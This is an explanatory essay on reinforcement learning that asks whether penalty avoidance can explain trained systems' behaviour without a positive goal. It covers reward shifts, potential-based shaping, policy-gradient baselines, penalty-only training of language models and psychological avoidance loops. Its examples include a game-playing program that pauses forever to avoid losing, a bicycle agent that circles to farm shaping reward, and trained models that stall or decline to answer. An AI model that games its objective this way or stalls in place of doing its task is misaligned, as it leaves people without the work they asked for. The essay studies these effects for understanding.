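# Can a learning system's avoidance of negative feedback explain its behaviour without a positive goal?

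## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by scoring what they do. The program acts, the training process returns a positive or negative score, and over many rounds the program comes to favour the actions that earned high scores. Programs that have received negative scores sometimes behave as if their only aim were to avoid them. For example, a robot stands still, or a language model declines to answer. Avoidance alone might explain this behaviour, or the program might also be working towards something. The two explanations can lead to different predictions about what the program will do when its situation changes.

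A program playing a falling-block game such as Tetris might stack its pieces badly until the pile climbs to the top of the screen, then pause the game just before the piece that would end it, and leave it paused. (A real program once did this, though it chose its buttons by searching ahead and not by reinforcement learning.) One explanation is that the program "wants" to avoid losing. This may be true, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others, and we need some terms to distinguish them.

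### Reward, penalty and return

At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. It then receives a reward, which in this field means any number the training process assigns to what the program did. A reward can be positive, zero or negative, and a negative reward is called a penalty. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose actions, and it gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. An episode is one complete run of the task, which here is one game. A null action, such as pausing, leaves things as they are. A program is stalling when it keeps choosing the null action instead of doing the task.

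Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the designer of the game player assigns −1 to losing and 0 to everything else, and the next piece is certain to end the game. Dropping the piece gives a return of −1. Pausing forever gives a return of 0, so pausing is better. With discounting, even a short delay improves the return. If γ = 0.9, a loss that arrives as the tenth reward from now counts as −0.9⁹, or about −0.39.

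Most choices involve chance, so we compare them by expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the designer keeps the penalty of −1 for losing and adds a reward of +1 for completing a row. The next piece completes a row with probability p and otherwise ends the game. If the program pauses straight after a success, dropping the piece has an expected return of 2p − 1, which beats the zero return from pausing now when p is above one half. If the designer raises the penalty for losing to −10, the expected return becomes 11p − 10, and dropping the piece is better only when p exceeds 10/11, about 91 per cent. The larger penalty makes the program pause earlier, and we can work this out without assuming that the program wants or fears anything.

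These sums concern the best policy, the one with the highest expected return. Training searches for that policy by trial and error and may well not reach it.

### Three things that "avoiding negative feedback" can mean

"Avoidance of negative feedback" can describe how the designer trained the program, what the best policy under the designer's rewards would do, or what goes on inside the program after training. People easily confuse these meanings because all three seem to apply in the paused game.

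The designer penalised losing during training, but it does not follow that the best policy avoids losing. Suppose instead that a new game begins after each loss, the return accumulates across games, and every completed row earns +1. Pausing on a full board still gives 0. Dropping the fatal piece gives −1 but starts a new game, whose rows may be worth, say, 12 after discounting. The best policy now loses on purpose, although the penalty for losing is unchanged.

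In the single game, where pausing on the full board is the best policy, the trained program could be just a long table that lists a button for each board pattern. The table lists "pause" for the full board because games in which the program paused there ended with a higher return. No entry represents losing. The program always avoids the penalised outcome, but it contains no aversion, if an aversion is a state inside a system that turns it away from an outcome. As Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), reward shapes a system but need not become its aim.

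A program with a real aversion to losing would behave differently from the table once the designer removed the pause button. If it could predict the loss, it might quit to the menu or slide the piece from side to side to gain time. The table would only select the next button in its order.

An aversion can also lead a program to avoid a penalty that the best policy would accept. A program that learns an aversion to losing in the single game may keep pausing at the top of the board after it is moved to the version with restarts, and so miss all the rows it could have completed.

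So even an observer who knows all the rewards cannot tell from them what the program has learned. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of goals consistent with the training rewards, and assumes that the trained system learns one of them. For the paused game, the set might include "never reach the end of the game", "keep the pile below the top" and "keep the picture on the screen still". Pausing on a full board serves all three, though the last is not an avoidance goal. The assumption that the system has learned a goal is also open to doubt, because the table of board patterns has none.

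### What counts as a positive goal

A positive goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about, changing its method when circumstances change. A program that completes rows only by repeating a fixed series of button presses does not have a positive goal in this sense, however many rows it completes. The case is stronger if the program still completes rows after the designer changes the shape of the pieces or the width of the board.

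A system's choices between alternatives can reveal a goal that a single course of behaviour does not. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by such a test, as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. A system can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. A similar test for the paused player would offer it a choice between staying paused and making a move that completes a row at no risk. If its only motive is an aversion to losing, it has no reason to prefer either option. A player that works towards completed rows will make the move, while one that works towards a still picture will stay paused, whether the board is empty or full.

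An old philosophical objection holds that avoiding something is the same as seeking its opposite. Ayars (2024), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, quotes Descartes, who held that whoever seeks riches necessarily shuns poverty, and whoever avoids disease seeks health. She also cites the philosopher Sumner, who held that an aversion to rain this afternoon is the same as an attraction to a dry afternoon, because exactly the same afternoon satisfies both. By this reasoning, a program that avoids losing has the positive goal of not losing, and no behaviour could be explained without a positive goal.

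Ayars thinks attraction and aversion are different kinds of desire. For example, one person might cross the room at a party because she is attracted to a stranger, and another because he is afraid of seeming antisocial. But Ayars's main argument is about what makes a life go well, and she allows that preference alone may be enough to explain action. Both people prefer talking to the stranger to staying put, and both cross the room. Her defence of the distinction is therefore little help to anyone who can observe only a machine's behaviour.

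It helps to ask how much an outcome rules out. A player can avoid losing by pausing, quitting, unplugging the console or playing superbly, but very few of the things a player could do would result in forty completed rows. Even if we call not losing a goal, it only restates the penalty and leaves the system indifferent among all the outcomes that aren't penalised. A positive goal in the sense that matters here has to specify something narrower than the absence of the penalised outcome.

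When the system has only one way to escape the penalty, avoiding the penalty and seeking that alternative produce the same behaviour. With a full board, pausing is the only escape, so the paused game by itself is poor evidence for either explanation.

An explanation of behaviour without a positive goal must identify what the system avoids and show that the behaviour follows from this avoidance and from facts that are not goals. These facts include the available actions, the system's habits, its prior (the tendencies it had before training), and how far ahead it can see. If the system always takes the same one of twenty harmless actions, avoidance does not explain why, so one of the other facts must. If it keeps reaching the same outcome by new routes, when it could have reached many others without a penalty, the explanation is doubtful.

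### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that avoidance of negative feedback explains what trained systems do has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that avoidance explains some of their behaviour, and the strong version is that it explains all of it, so the explanation never needs a positive goal.

The weak claim requires little. Ayars notes that many human desires are mixed, as when a teacher prepares her classes both to benefit her students and to escape the shame of a bad lesson. A trained system could be mixed in the same way, completing rows because it works towards that goal and pausing because it has an aversion to losing.

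The strong claim must also explain what the player did before the pause. Suppose the player completes rows for ten minutes and then pauses the game just before losing. If losing is penalised and nothing else is penalised or rewarded, pausing on the first piece and pausing on the last both give a return of 0, so an aversion to losing doesn't explain why the player kept playing for ten minutes.

A defender of the strong claim could reply that the program may see only a few moves ahead, so that losing does not affect its choices until the pile is high. Or it may have started with a habit of pressing the playing buttons, which no penalty changed while the pile was low. Both replies add a fact about the program without giving it a goal. The rival explanation is that the program played because it had the goal of completing rows. Watching the ten minutes again will not show which explanation is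 right, but changing the shapes of the pieces might. A habit of pressing certain buttons should then fail, while a program with the goal of completing rows might still succeed.

Pure avoidance need not produce idleness, so the strong claim can't be dismissed by assuming that it must. Ayars describes a professor who teaches only to keep her job, marks papers only to escape her students' anger, and does research only because she fears insignificance. Her days are full and look purposeful. The example is invented and proves nothing about actual professors or programs, but it is coherent. She stays busy because idleness would bring so many of the things she fears, whereas the game player can pause without penalty.

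### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

The terms for feedback can mislead anyone who moves between psychology and machine learning. In psychology, reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to whether the consequence adds something or takes something away, as *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* explains.

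| | The behaviour becomes more frequent | The behaviour becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Something appears after the behaviour | Positive reinforcement: a dog sits and gets food | Positive punishment: an animal acts and feels a puff of air |
| Something goes away after the behaviour | Negative reinforcement: a rat presses a bar and a shock stops | Negative punishment: a dog jumps up and the food disappears |

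Negative reinforcement strengthens behaviour. Many people mistake it for punishment because of the everyday sense of "negative", and *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* finds the same confusion among animal trainers. According to the dog-training review, some researchers would drop the distinction between positive and negative.

In recent machine-learning work, "negative reinforcement" means something close to the opposite of what it means in psychology. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, where an automatic check assigns +1 to a correct response and −1 to an incorrect one. They separated the training signal from correct responses from the signal from incorrect ones, and in some runs used only the latter. That part of the objective amounts to minimising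 the total probability of incorrect responses. A psychologist would call this punishment. A plainer name is penalty-only training, which lowers the probability of bad outputs and never directly raises that of good ones.

Even "learning from negative samples" can mean learning to imitate correct answers rather than learning from penalties. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of training, lists a common method in which a teacher model rewrites wrong reasoning or corrects its errors, and the model in training then learns to imitate the result.

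The usual psychological scheme treats withholding an expected reward as a punishment for acting. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* argues that, in the framework of reinforcement learning, a withheld reward instead reinforces the null action, "doing nothing", while a puff of air does punish the action. If a player has only two buttons, one to drop the piece and one to pause, the final probabilities cannot distinguish these readings. When the chance of dropping the piece falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the chance of pausing rises from 0.4 to 0.6, whichever of the two the training acted on. With more buttons, a penalty on one does not determine which of the others becomes more likely. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the probability moved towards the answers that the model's prior already favoured.

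## What changes when a reward is rewritten as a penalty

A designer who wants a robot to reach a door can reward it for arriving or penalise it for every second it spends elsewhere. If both schemes rank every course of action in the same order, they have the same best policy, even though we might describe the first robot as seeking the door and the second as avoiding delay. When the rankings differ, it is mainly because the robot goes on receiving rewards or penalties for longer under some courses of action than under others.

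### Adding a constant to every reward

The simplest case is a task of fixed length. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, an exercise sheet from the Technical University of Munich, describes a task in which reaching the goal earns +1, running into the edge of the world earns −1 and everything else earns 0. Every episode lasts the same number of steps, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a constant C to every reward, the total for a program with 20 steps left changes by 20C whatever it does, so the best policy stays the same. This holds even if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, which turns them into 0, −2 and −1 and leaves none positive.

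Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless in a task that never ends, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ). If episodes can end at different times, however, an episode of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) note in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant makes it best to end the episode as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough constant makes it best to keep the episode going.

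Even when episodes vary in length, a designer can sometimes replace all the rewards with penalties and keep the same best policy. De Asis and colleagues trained programs to cross a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In one version, every step gave −1. In the other, the step that reached the far corner gave 1 and all other steps gave 0. A path of n steps has a return of 9 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 10 in the first version and 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ in the second. Multiplying by 9 and subtracting 10 doesn't change which path is best, so the shortest route is best in both versions. The best policy for a program can therefore be to head for one particular square, even if the program has never received a positive reward.

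### Pausing or playing

The falling-block game shows what happens when only one option can end the episode. Suppose the program chooses at each step between playing and pausing. Each step of play carries a 5 per cent chance of a loss, which brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Pausing brings no penalty and can last for ever. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

Let V be the expected return from playing until a loss. A step of play either loses the game or leaves the program where it was, one step later:

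V = 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 0.99 × V

This gives V = −0.05/0.0595, or about −0.84. Pausing gives 0, so the best policy never plays.

Now suppose the designer subtracts 0.02 from the reward at every step, paused or not. Pausing for ever gives −0.02/0.01 = −2, and playing gives −0.07/0.0595, or about −1.18. Playing until the loss is now the better choice, because the loss ends the deductions. If the deduction is c per step, a loss subtracts 1 but avoids later deductions worth 99c, so playing is better when c is above 1/99, or about 0.0101.

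This scheme does not reward the program for playing well, because losing at once gives a better result than playing on. A move that lost the game immediately would give −1.02, while more careful play, with a 2 per cent risk of losing at each step, would give about −1.34.

The designer could instead penalise only paused steps. Pausing for ever then gives a return of −100 times the penalty, so playing is better if the penalty is above about 0.0084. No reward is positive here either, but careful play now helps. Cutting the risk of losing from 5 to 2 per cent raises the return from −0.84 to about −0.67, while losing on purpose still gives −1.

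Finally, the designer could leave pausing free and pay for each step of play. Playing then wins if the payment is above 0.05.

| Scoring, in addition to −1 for a loss | Pause for ever | Play until a loss | Lose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 | −0.84 | −1 |
| −0.02 for every step | −2 | −1.18 | −1.02 |
| −0.02 for each paused step | −2 | −0.84 | −1 |
| +0.06 for each step of play | 0 | +0.17 | −0.94 |

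Penalising each paused step and rewarding each step of play by the same amount give play the same advantage per step. But to make playing better than pausing for ever, the reward has to be about six times as large as the penalty, because the penalty has much longer to add up. After discounting, pausing for ever is equivalent to 100 steps, while playing until a loss is equivalent to only about 17. If a loss carried a penalty of 1 but let the game continue, the reward for playing and the penalty for pausing would both have to exceed 0.05.

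Sometimes nobody chooses the constant added to the rewards. A common way to obtain rewards is to ask people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, then fit a reward function to their answers. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the answers can't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that in tasks of varying length, this arbitrary constant can decide whether ending the task is desirable. One remedy is to treat the end of a task as a state that lasts forever and earns 0, which gives zero a definite meaning. Without such a remedy, a program might stall or hurry to finish because of a constant that people's preferences didn't determine.

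### Changing the rewards without changing the best policy

Designers often add extra rewards as hints, which is called reward shaping, and these can accidentally change the task. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) describes the case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same title by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

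In Klassen's small model of the problem, the reward is −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that keeps going back and forth will eventually collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

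Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add only differences in potential. When the program moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. In the sum of the discounted extra rewards over an episode, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the potential of the end state is 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Nothing the program does changes this sum, so it doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

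In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal add 3 for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back. A trip forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the hints. The new penalty for moving away cancels a reward that the bicycle could otherwise collect repeatedly, and the task stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As De Asis and colleagues restate it, no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without assumptions about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. The original guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed during training, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many current methods change the added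 term as the program learns, and examines when such guarantees still hold.

The theorem also explains why a constant penalty changed the best policy in the pausing example. De Asis and colleagues show that subtracting b from every reward amounts to giving every state the potential b/(1 − γ). But the end state must have potential 0, so the step that ends the episode needs a penalty of b/(1 − γ) instead of b. With b = 0.02, the penalty on the losing step must therefore be 2. Pausing is then worth −2 and playing about −2.84, which restores the original gap of 0.84. Losing no longer reduces the total penalty, because the final penalty equals the discounted sum of losing 0.02 at every step for ever.

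### What a constant does to learning

Adding a constant to the reward can affect the search for the best policy even when it leaves that policy unchanged. De Asis and colleagues compared two scoring schemes with the same best policy in a grid task. Programs completed fewer episodes in the same amount of training when the only reward came on arrival, and the researchers suggest that exploration may have been harder in that version.

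The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and usually selects the action with the highest estimate. If all the estimates start at 0 and every step gives a reward of -1, the estimate for an action falls when the program tries it, so the program moves on to actions it has not tried. If steps give a reward of 0 instead, the estimates stay at 0 until the program happens to reach the goal.

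*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) uses this effect deliberately. Subtracting a constant from every reward makes the starting estimates too high by comparison, which encourages exploration, so a stream of small penalties can keep the program trying new actions. Adding a constant makes the estimates too low, which favours actions that have already worked. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved an exact version for potentials, in which adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as starting the estimates at the potentials.

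Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The program samples an action, observes the return R, and changes its parameters θ in proportion to R × ∇log π(a), where ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The action therefore becomes more likely if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative. Adding 10 to every return leaves the update unchanged on average, even if all the returns become positive and each update makes the sampled action more likely.

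The average update, however, stays the same. Adding k to every return adds this to the expected update:

Σ π(a) × k × ∇log π(a) = k Σ ∇π(a) = k ∇(Σ π(a)) = k ∇(1) = 0

The first step uses the fact that π(a) × ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a). The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. If the program moves towards every action but more strongly towards the better ones, the better ones become more likely and the rest less likely.

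For example, suppose a system chooses between two equally likely actions, A and B, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of A. Each update to θ is the return multiplied by ½ after A, or by −½ after B.

| Return from A, from B | Change in θ after A | Change in θ after B | Average change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1, 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.06 |
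| 0.5, −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 10, 9 | +5 | −4.5 | +0.25 | 22.6 |

In every row, the program learns to prefer A at the same average rate. But in the last row, a single sample of B pushes the program strongly towards B, so the difference between A and B shows only after many samples.

This result applies to a constant added to the return of a whole run. A penalty of 0.02 per step adds up to different totals for runs of different lengths, so in the pausing example it changes both the average update and the best policy.

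The calculation also applies to penalty-only training. On the mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues used to train language models, a designer could score correct answers +1 and incorrect ones 0, or correct answers 0 and incorrect ones −1. The first scheme only strengthens correct answers and the second only weakens incorrect ones, but because their scores differ by a constant of 1, their expected updates are identical for samples drawn from the current policy. If the two schemes produce different models, the cause must be noise in individual updates or some detail that the calculation leaves out.

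Some methods remove the constant. In group-relative training, a language model answers the same problem several times, and the training process subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), if a fraction p of the answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the correct answers receive a weight of 1 − p and the incorrect ones −p. Scoring correct answers 0 and incorrect ones −1 produces the same weights, so the model's updates are the same whether the designer wrote rewards or penalties.

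The cancellation fails when the samples come from a different policy, such as an older version of the model, unless training corrects for the difference. A positive constant then pulls the model towards whatever the older policy did, and a negative constant pushes it away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that shifting rewards upwards to soften the negative ones works by keeping the model close to the policy that supplied the samples. Softening them may be reasonable because, according to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), failures sampled from another policy are not especially useful to learn from, since the current model might not have made them.

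### Whether positive and negative motivation differ

In an online discussion of motivation, the AI researcher Leo Gao inferred that positive and negative motivation don't differ fundamentally, because shifting every reward leaves the average update unchanged. A shift that made mildly unpleasant things mildly pleasant would make learning somewhat faster or slower, he argued, but the learner would converge to the same behaviour. Gao suggested that positive and negative motivation feel different to people because evolution gave us a fixed zero point, suited to the rewards our ancestors could expect.

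Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, who thinks the distinction becomes sharp if goals are models of the world, replied that such convergence results have little bearing on realistic learners. A learner in a very large world experiences only a tiny part of it and must generalise to the rest, so shifting the rewards might break its learning entirely. Gao answered that people's zero points do seem to shift, for example in mild depression or mild mania, and that people in these states learn only a little more slowly. He gave no data for this impression.

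Gao supported his claim about speed with a short proof that moving rewards away from an average of zero increases the variance of the updates. If g stands for ∇log π(a), adding k to every return changes the variance by

2k E[R g²] + k² E[g²]

where E is the average over sampled actions. Gao took both terms to be non-negative for any positive k. This is true of the second term, but the first can be negative. Suppose the program takes action A 90 per cent of the time for a return of 1, and action B 10 per cent of the time for a return of −9, so that the average return is 0. With one parameter, as in the table above, g is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. E[R g²] is then −0.72, and E[g²] is 0.09. Adding 8 to both returns lowers the variance from 5.76 to zero, because either action now changes θ by exactly 0.9. Only when k exceeds 16 does the variance rise above its original level.

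The example reflects a common pattern. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond variance reduction* that as training proceeds, g² typically becomes smaller for the actions with high rewards, which makes the first term negative. An average return of zero is therefore not always the least noisy choice, but Gao's larger point still holds, because the k² term dominates for large shifts and the average update remains the same.

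Variance also explains only part of the effect. Chung and colleagues compared two constants that gave the same variance, one above and one below the value that minimises variance, on a task with three actions that earned 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a method that rescales updates so that rare actions have larger effects. When the constant made the adjusted rewards higher, the program quickly settled on one action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. When the constant made them lower, all 15 runs shown ended at the best action, though some took longer.

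If most adjusted rewards are positive, the program becomes more likely to repeat almost anything it tries. If most are negative, it keeps moving away from what it has just done. In a choice between actions worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues added 1 to both rewards and ran the program 100 times at each of three step sizes. Between 5 and 22 per cent of the runs became stuck on the worse action.

A similar pattern appeared in a 10 by 10 grid with four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lay near the start and a goal worth 1 lay in the furthest room. With the largest upward shift, the program settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With downward shifts, it tended to earn more but did not fully settle on the best policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that subtracting a baseline may help mainly by preventing this early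 commitment, and less by reducing variance.

Gao's claim does hold for ordinary policy gradient in a simple setting. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the method, with no baseline and any constant learning rate, converges to the best action with probability 1. The proof covers a single repeated choice among finitely many actions, with bounded rewards and no two actions tied on average. Adding a constant to every reward preserves these conditions, so the program still converges to the same action. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient could also stay near a poor policy for a long time when the rewards were shifted upwards.

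Ngo's objection therefore still holds when training is finite. Chung and colleagues' experiments support it even in a world of about a hundred squares, though they don't test generalisation to unseen situations, which was his concern. They also show that stalling need not come from penalties, since the programs that got stuck were those whose feedback was mostly positive.

### A theory with a natural zero

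In reinforcement learning the designer decides where zero lies. The decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey has a natural zero instead. It assigns a desirability, U, to propositions, which are claims that may turn out to be true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Learning something that was certain anyway, such as "either I will win the lottery or I won't", is neither good nor bad news, so its desirability is 0. For any proposition X, it follows that

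P(X) × U(X) + P(not X) × U(not X) = 0

If there is a 1 per cent chance of something worth 99, its absence is worth −1, because the expected gain and loss balance (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). A losing lottery ticket is only slightly bad news because its holder already expected to lose. If the chance of winning were one half and the gap between winning and losing were still 100, winning would be worth 50 and losing −50.

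The theory doesn't allow adding a constant to every desirability, because that would make a certainty good or bad news. Positive therefore always means better than expected, and negative means worse. Whenever X has a positive desirability, its negation has a negative one, so an agent in this theory can't be averse to losing without also being attracted to not losing. This agrees with Descartes's view of avoidance.

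The weights in group-relative training have the same form. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1 − p and each incorrect one gets −p, so the average is 0. When a model answers a problem correctly 99 times in 100, each correct answer has a weight of 0.01 and the single wrong answer has a weight of −0.99, even if the designer specified only rewards for correct answers.

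## Whether avoidance alone can give behaviour a direction

A program can avoid losing in countless ways, and an aversion to losing doesn't favour any of them. This suggests that avoidance alone cannot explain why a system reliably reaches one particular outcome, which would count against the strong claim. The strength of this argument depends on whether the system can detect only that something is wrong or also whether things are getting worse.

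### Steering with beacons

A participant in the discussion between Ngo and Gao recalled an argument by the writer Malcolm Ocean that moving away from things cannot aim at a target, except perhaps in a world with one dimension. Suppose we want a walker to stop at one exact spot, using beacons that attract or repel it. In a corridor, two repelling beacons can trap the walker between them. In an open field, we could place repelling beacons in a ring around the spot, but a walker who starts outside the ring will probably stay outside. With a lot of work, we might herd the walker to the spot by moving the beacons, then close in. A bird could also escape upwards. In all these settings, a single attracting beacon on the spot is enough.

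Repelling beacons can confine a walker more easily than this suggests. A walker that refuses to move closer to any beacon is stuck once every direction leads towards at least one of them. This takes two beacons in a corridor, three in a field and four in the air, one more than the number of dimensions. But the walker gets stuck wherever it happens to be among the beacons, which may not be the chosen spot.

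If the walker instead moves to wherever the combined repulsion is weaker, the result depends on how the repulsion fades with distance. If it fades with the square of the distance, like the force between electric charges, Earnshaw's theorem implies that no set of fixed beacons, however many, can hold a bird at a point in mid-air. If it fades with the cube of the distance, four beacons at the corners of a regular tetrahedron can hold the bird at the centre. Repulsion can therefore sometimes guide the bird to a particular point, if it starts close enough.

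Ocean's picture also makes attraction look easier than it often is, because the walker in it can detect the attracting beacon from anywhere and has nothing in its way. If the beacon is behind a U-shaped wall, a walker that always heads straight for it will get stuck.

One reply to Ocean is that enough penalties leave only one way to go. In the grid task of De Asis and colleagues, every step gave −1, and the best policy still headed for the far corner. Because every alternative was penalised, avoiding penalties determined the outcome as narrowly as any positive goal would. However, the designer had to choose the corner as the place where the penalties would stop.

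A program trained only with penalties may have trouble finding the behaviour that avoids them. Suppose it makes 20 choices, each between two options, and the training process gives −1 to every combination except one, which gets 0. There are 2²⁰ combinations, so a program that guesses at random needs about a million attempts on average. If the penalty is instead −1 for each wrong choice, the program can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that reduce the penalty, and find the best combination in at most 21 attempts. Neither version contains a positive reward, and both have the same best combination, but only the second gives the program a direction to follow, because its penalties differ between wrong combinations.

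Avoidance can also have a direction because the environment offers few exits. People who flee a fire in a room with one door all arrive at the door, and we don't need to suppose that any of them had the goal of reaching it. We could test this by adding a second door closer to them. People who only want to escape the fire should use the new door, while someone who was heading for the first door anyway should still go to it.

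### Anti-goals

In psychology, Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Discrepancy-Enlarging Loops, and Three Further Issues*, describe avoidance as a feedback loop that pushes a person away from an "anti-goal". *Self-Regulation Processes and Health* (Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues, 2006) explains that a feedback loop compares a person's present situation with a reference value and adjusts behaviour according to the difference. When the reference value is a goal, the loop reduces the difference, as a thermostat does. When it is an anti-goal, the loop increases the difference, and any direction away from the anti-goal works equally well.

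The terms are confusing here too, because in control theory a loop that increases a difference is a positive feedback loop. Avoidance therefore involves positive feedback, and approach involves negative feedback.

Approaching a goal brings people from different starting points to the same place, but avoidance can spread them out. Suppose two people start a metre apart on the same side of a snake, in line with it, and each step increases a person's distance from the snake by a tenth. After 50 steps, each person is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as far from the snake as at the start, and the two are about 117 metres apart. If each step instead reduced a person's distance to a goal on that line by a tenth, each would end up at 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of the original distance, and the two would be about 5 millimetres apart.

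The avoidance loop also has no distance at which it stops. Carver and Scheier think a negative feedback loop probably constrains or overrides it at some point. Rasmussen and colleagues similarly note that trying to avoid something often leads to approaching something else. For example, the person who runs from the snake might start heading for their car.

But an approach loop doesn't always stop the flight. Put the snake at 0 and the car at 10 metres, and let x be the person's position. At each step the person moves by

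kx − m(x − 10)

where k is the strength of the avoidance and m is the strength of the approach. If k = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the movement is 2 − 0.1x, which reaches zero at 20 metres. The person stops 10 metres beyond the car. If k = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the movement is 1 + 0.1x, and the person runs past the car and never stops.

In *The dynamics of avoidance goal regulation*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem when they simulated a more detailed model. Controlling avoidance with a positive feedback loop produced runaway behaviour even when an approach goal was present, whereas a negative feedback loop produced stable behaviour that fitted existing theory better.

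A loop that reduces a difference can produce avoidance. For example, a person might compare their current distance from a snake with a safe distance, say 30 metres, and move away until the two match. They then stop at 30 metres without having approached anything in particular, because every point at least that far away is equally acceptable. So when a system stops fleeing, we cannot infer that a positive goal has taken over.

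The lack of a destination also makes progress harder to judge. Someone running from a snake can tell how far they have come, but may not know how far they still have to go. Elliot, Schüler and colleagues (2013), in *Avoidance motivation is resource depleting*, argue that avoidance doesn't guide people in a concrete direction or give them a clear sense of progress, and that at best it brings relief.

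Eder and Hommel (2013) argue in *Anticipatory Control of Approach and Avoidance* that avoidance does have a goal, which is to prevent an undesired consequence. In their account, people act because of the consequences they anticipate, which would explain how someone can avoid a danger that isn't yet present. But such a goal can be as broad as the anti-goal it replaces.

### Continuing and changing direction

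Ngo's view that positive and negative motivation differ sharply depends on what a goal is. In the theories Ngo had in mind, a goal is a model of part of the world, and the system moves towards or away from what the model describes. A designer can't add a constant to such a model, as they could to a list of rewards to make the negative ones positive.

An engineer working towards a detailed model of a finished bridge can see from it where the supports go. If the engineer had only a detailed model of a collapsed bridge to avoid, it might show which joint failed, but it wouldn't determine what to build. The engineer could use it to reject bad designs, but would need another source of designs.

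Gao replied that a system can also move towards or away from things according to their rewards, as policy-gradient methods do. But this assumes that the system already has a set of actions to choose from, including the one it should end up choosing. Ngo's distinction matters most when a system has to construct the possible actions itself.

In reply to Ngo, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that the distinction is very old. Some bacteria move by "run and tumble". They keep swimming in the same direction when things are going well (the run) and pick a new direction at random when things are going badly (the tumble). Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* proposes that human thought works similarly. Each thought has a valence, a signal for how appealing it is. If someone thinks of opening a window and the valence is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If the valence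 is negative, the brain discards the thought and looks, partly at random, for another.

In this account, the zero point helps determine whether a person continues with a plan. Byrnes compares the present plan with an estimate of how good a new random plan would be. If the present plan is much better, the person should continue, and if it is much worse, they should try something else. Adding the same amount to the value of every plan also raises the estimate, so the decision doesn't change. Shifting the signal without moving the threshold would make the person persist with worse plans or abandon better ones.

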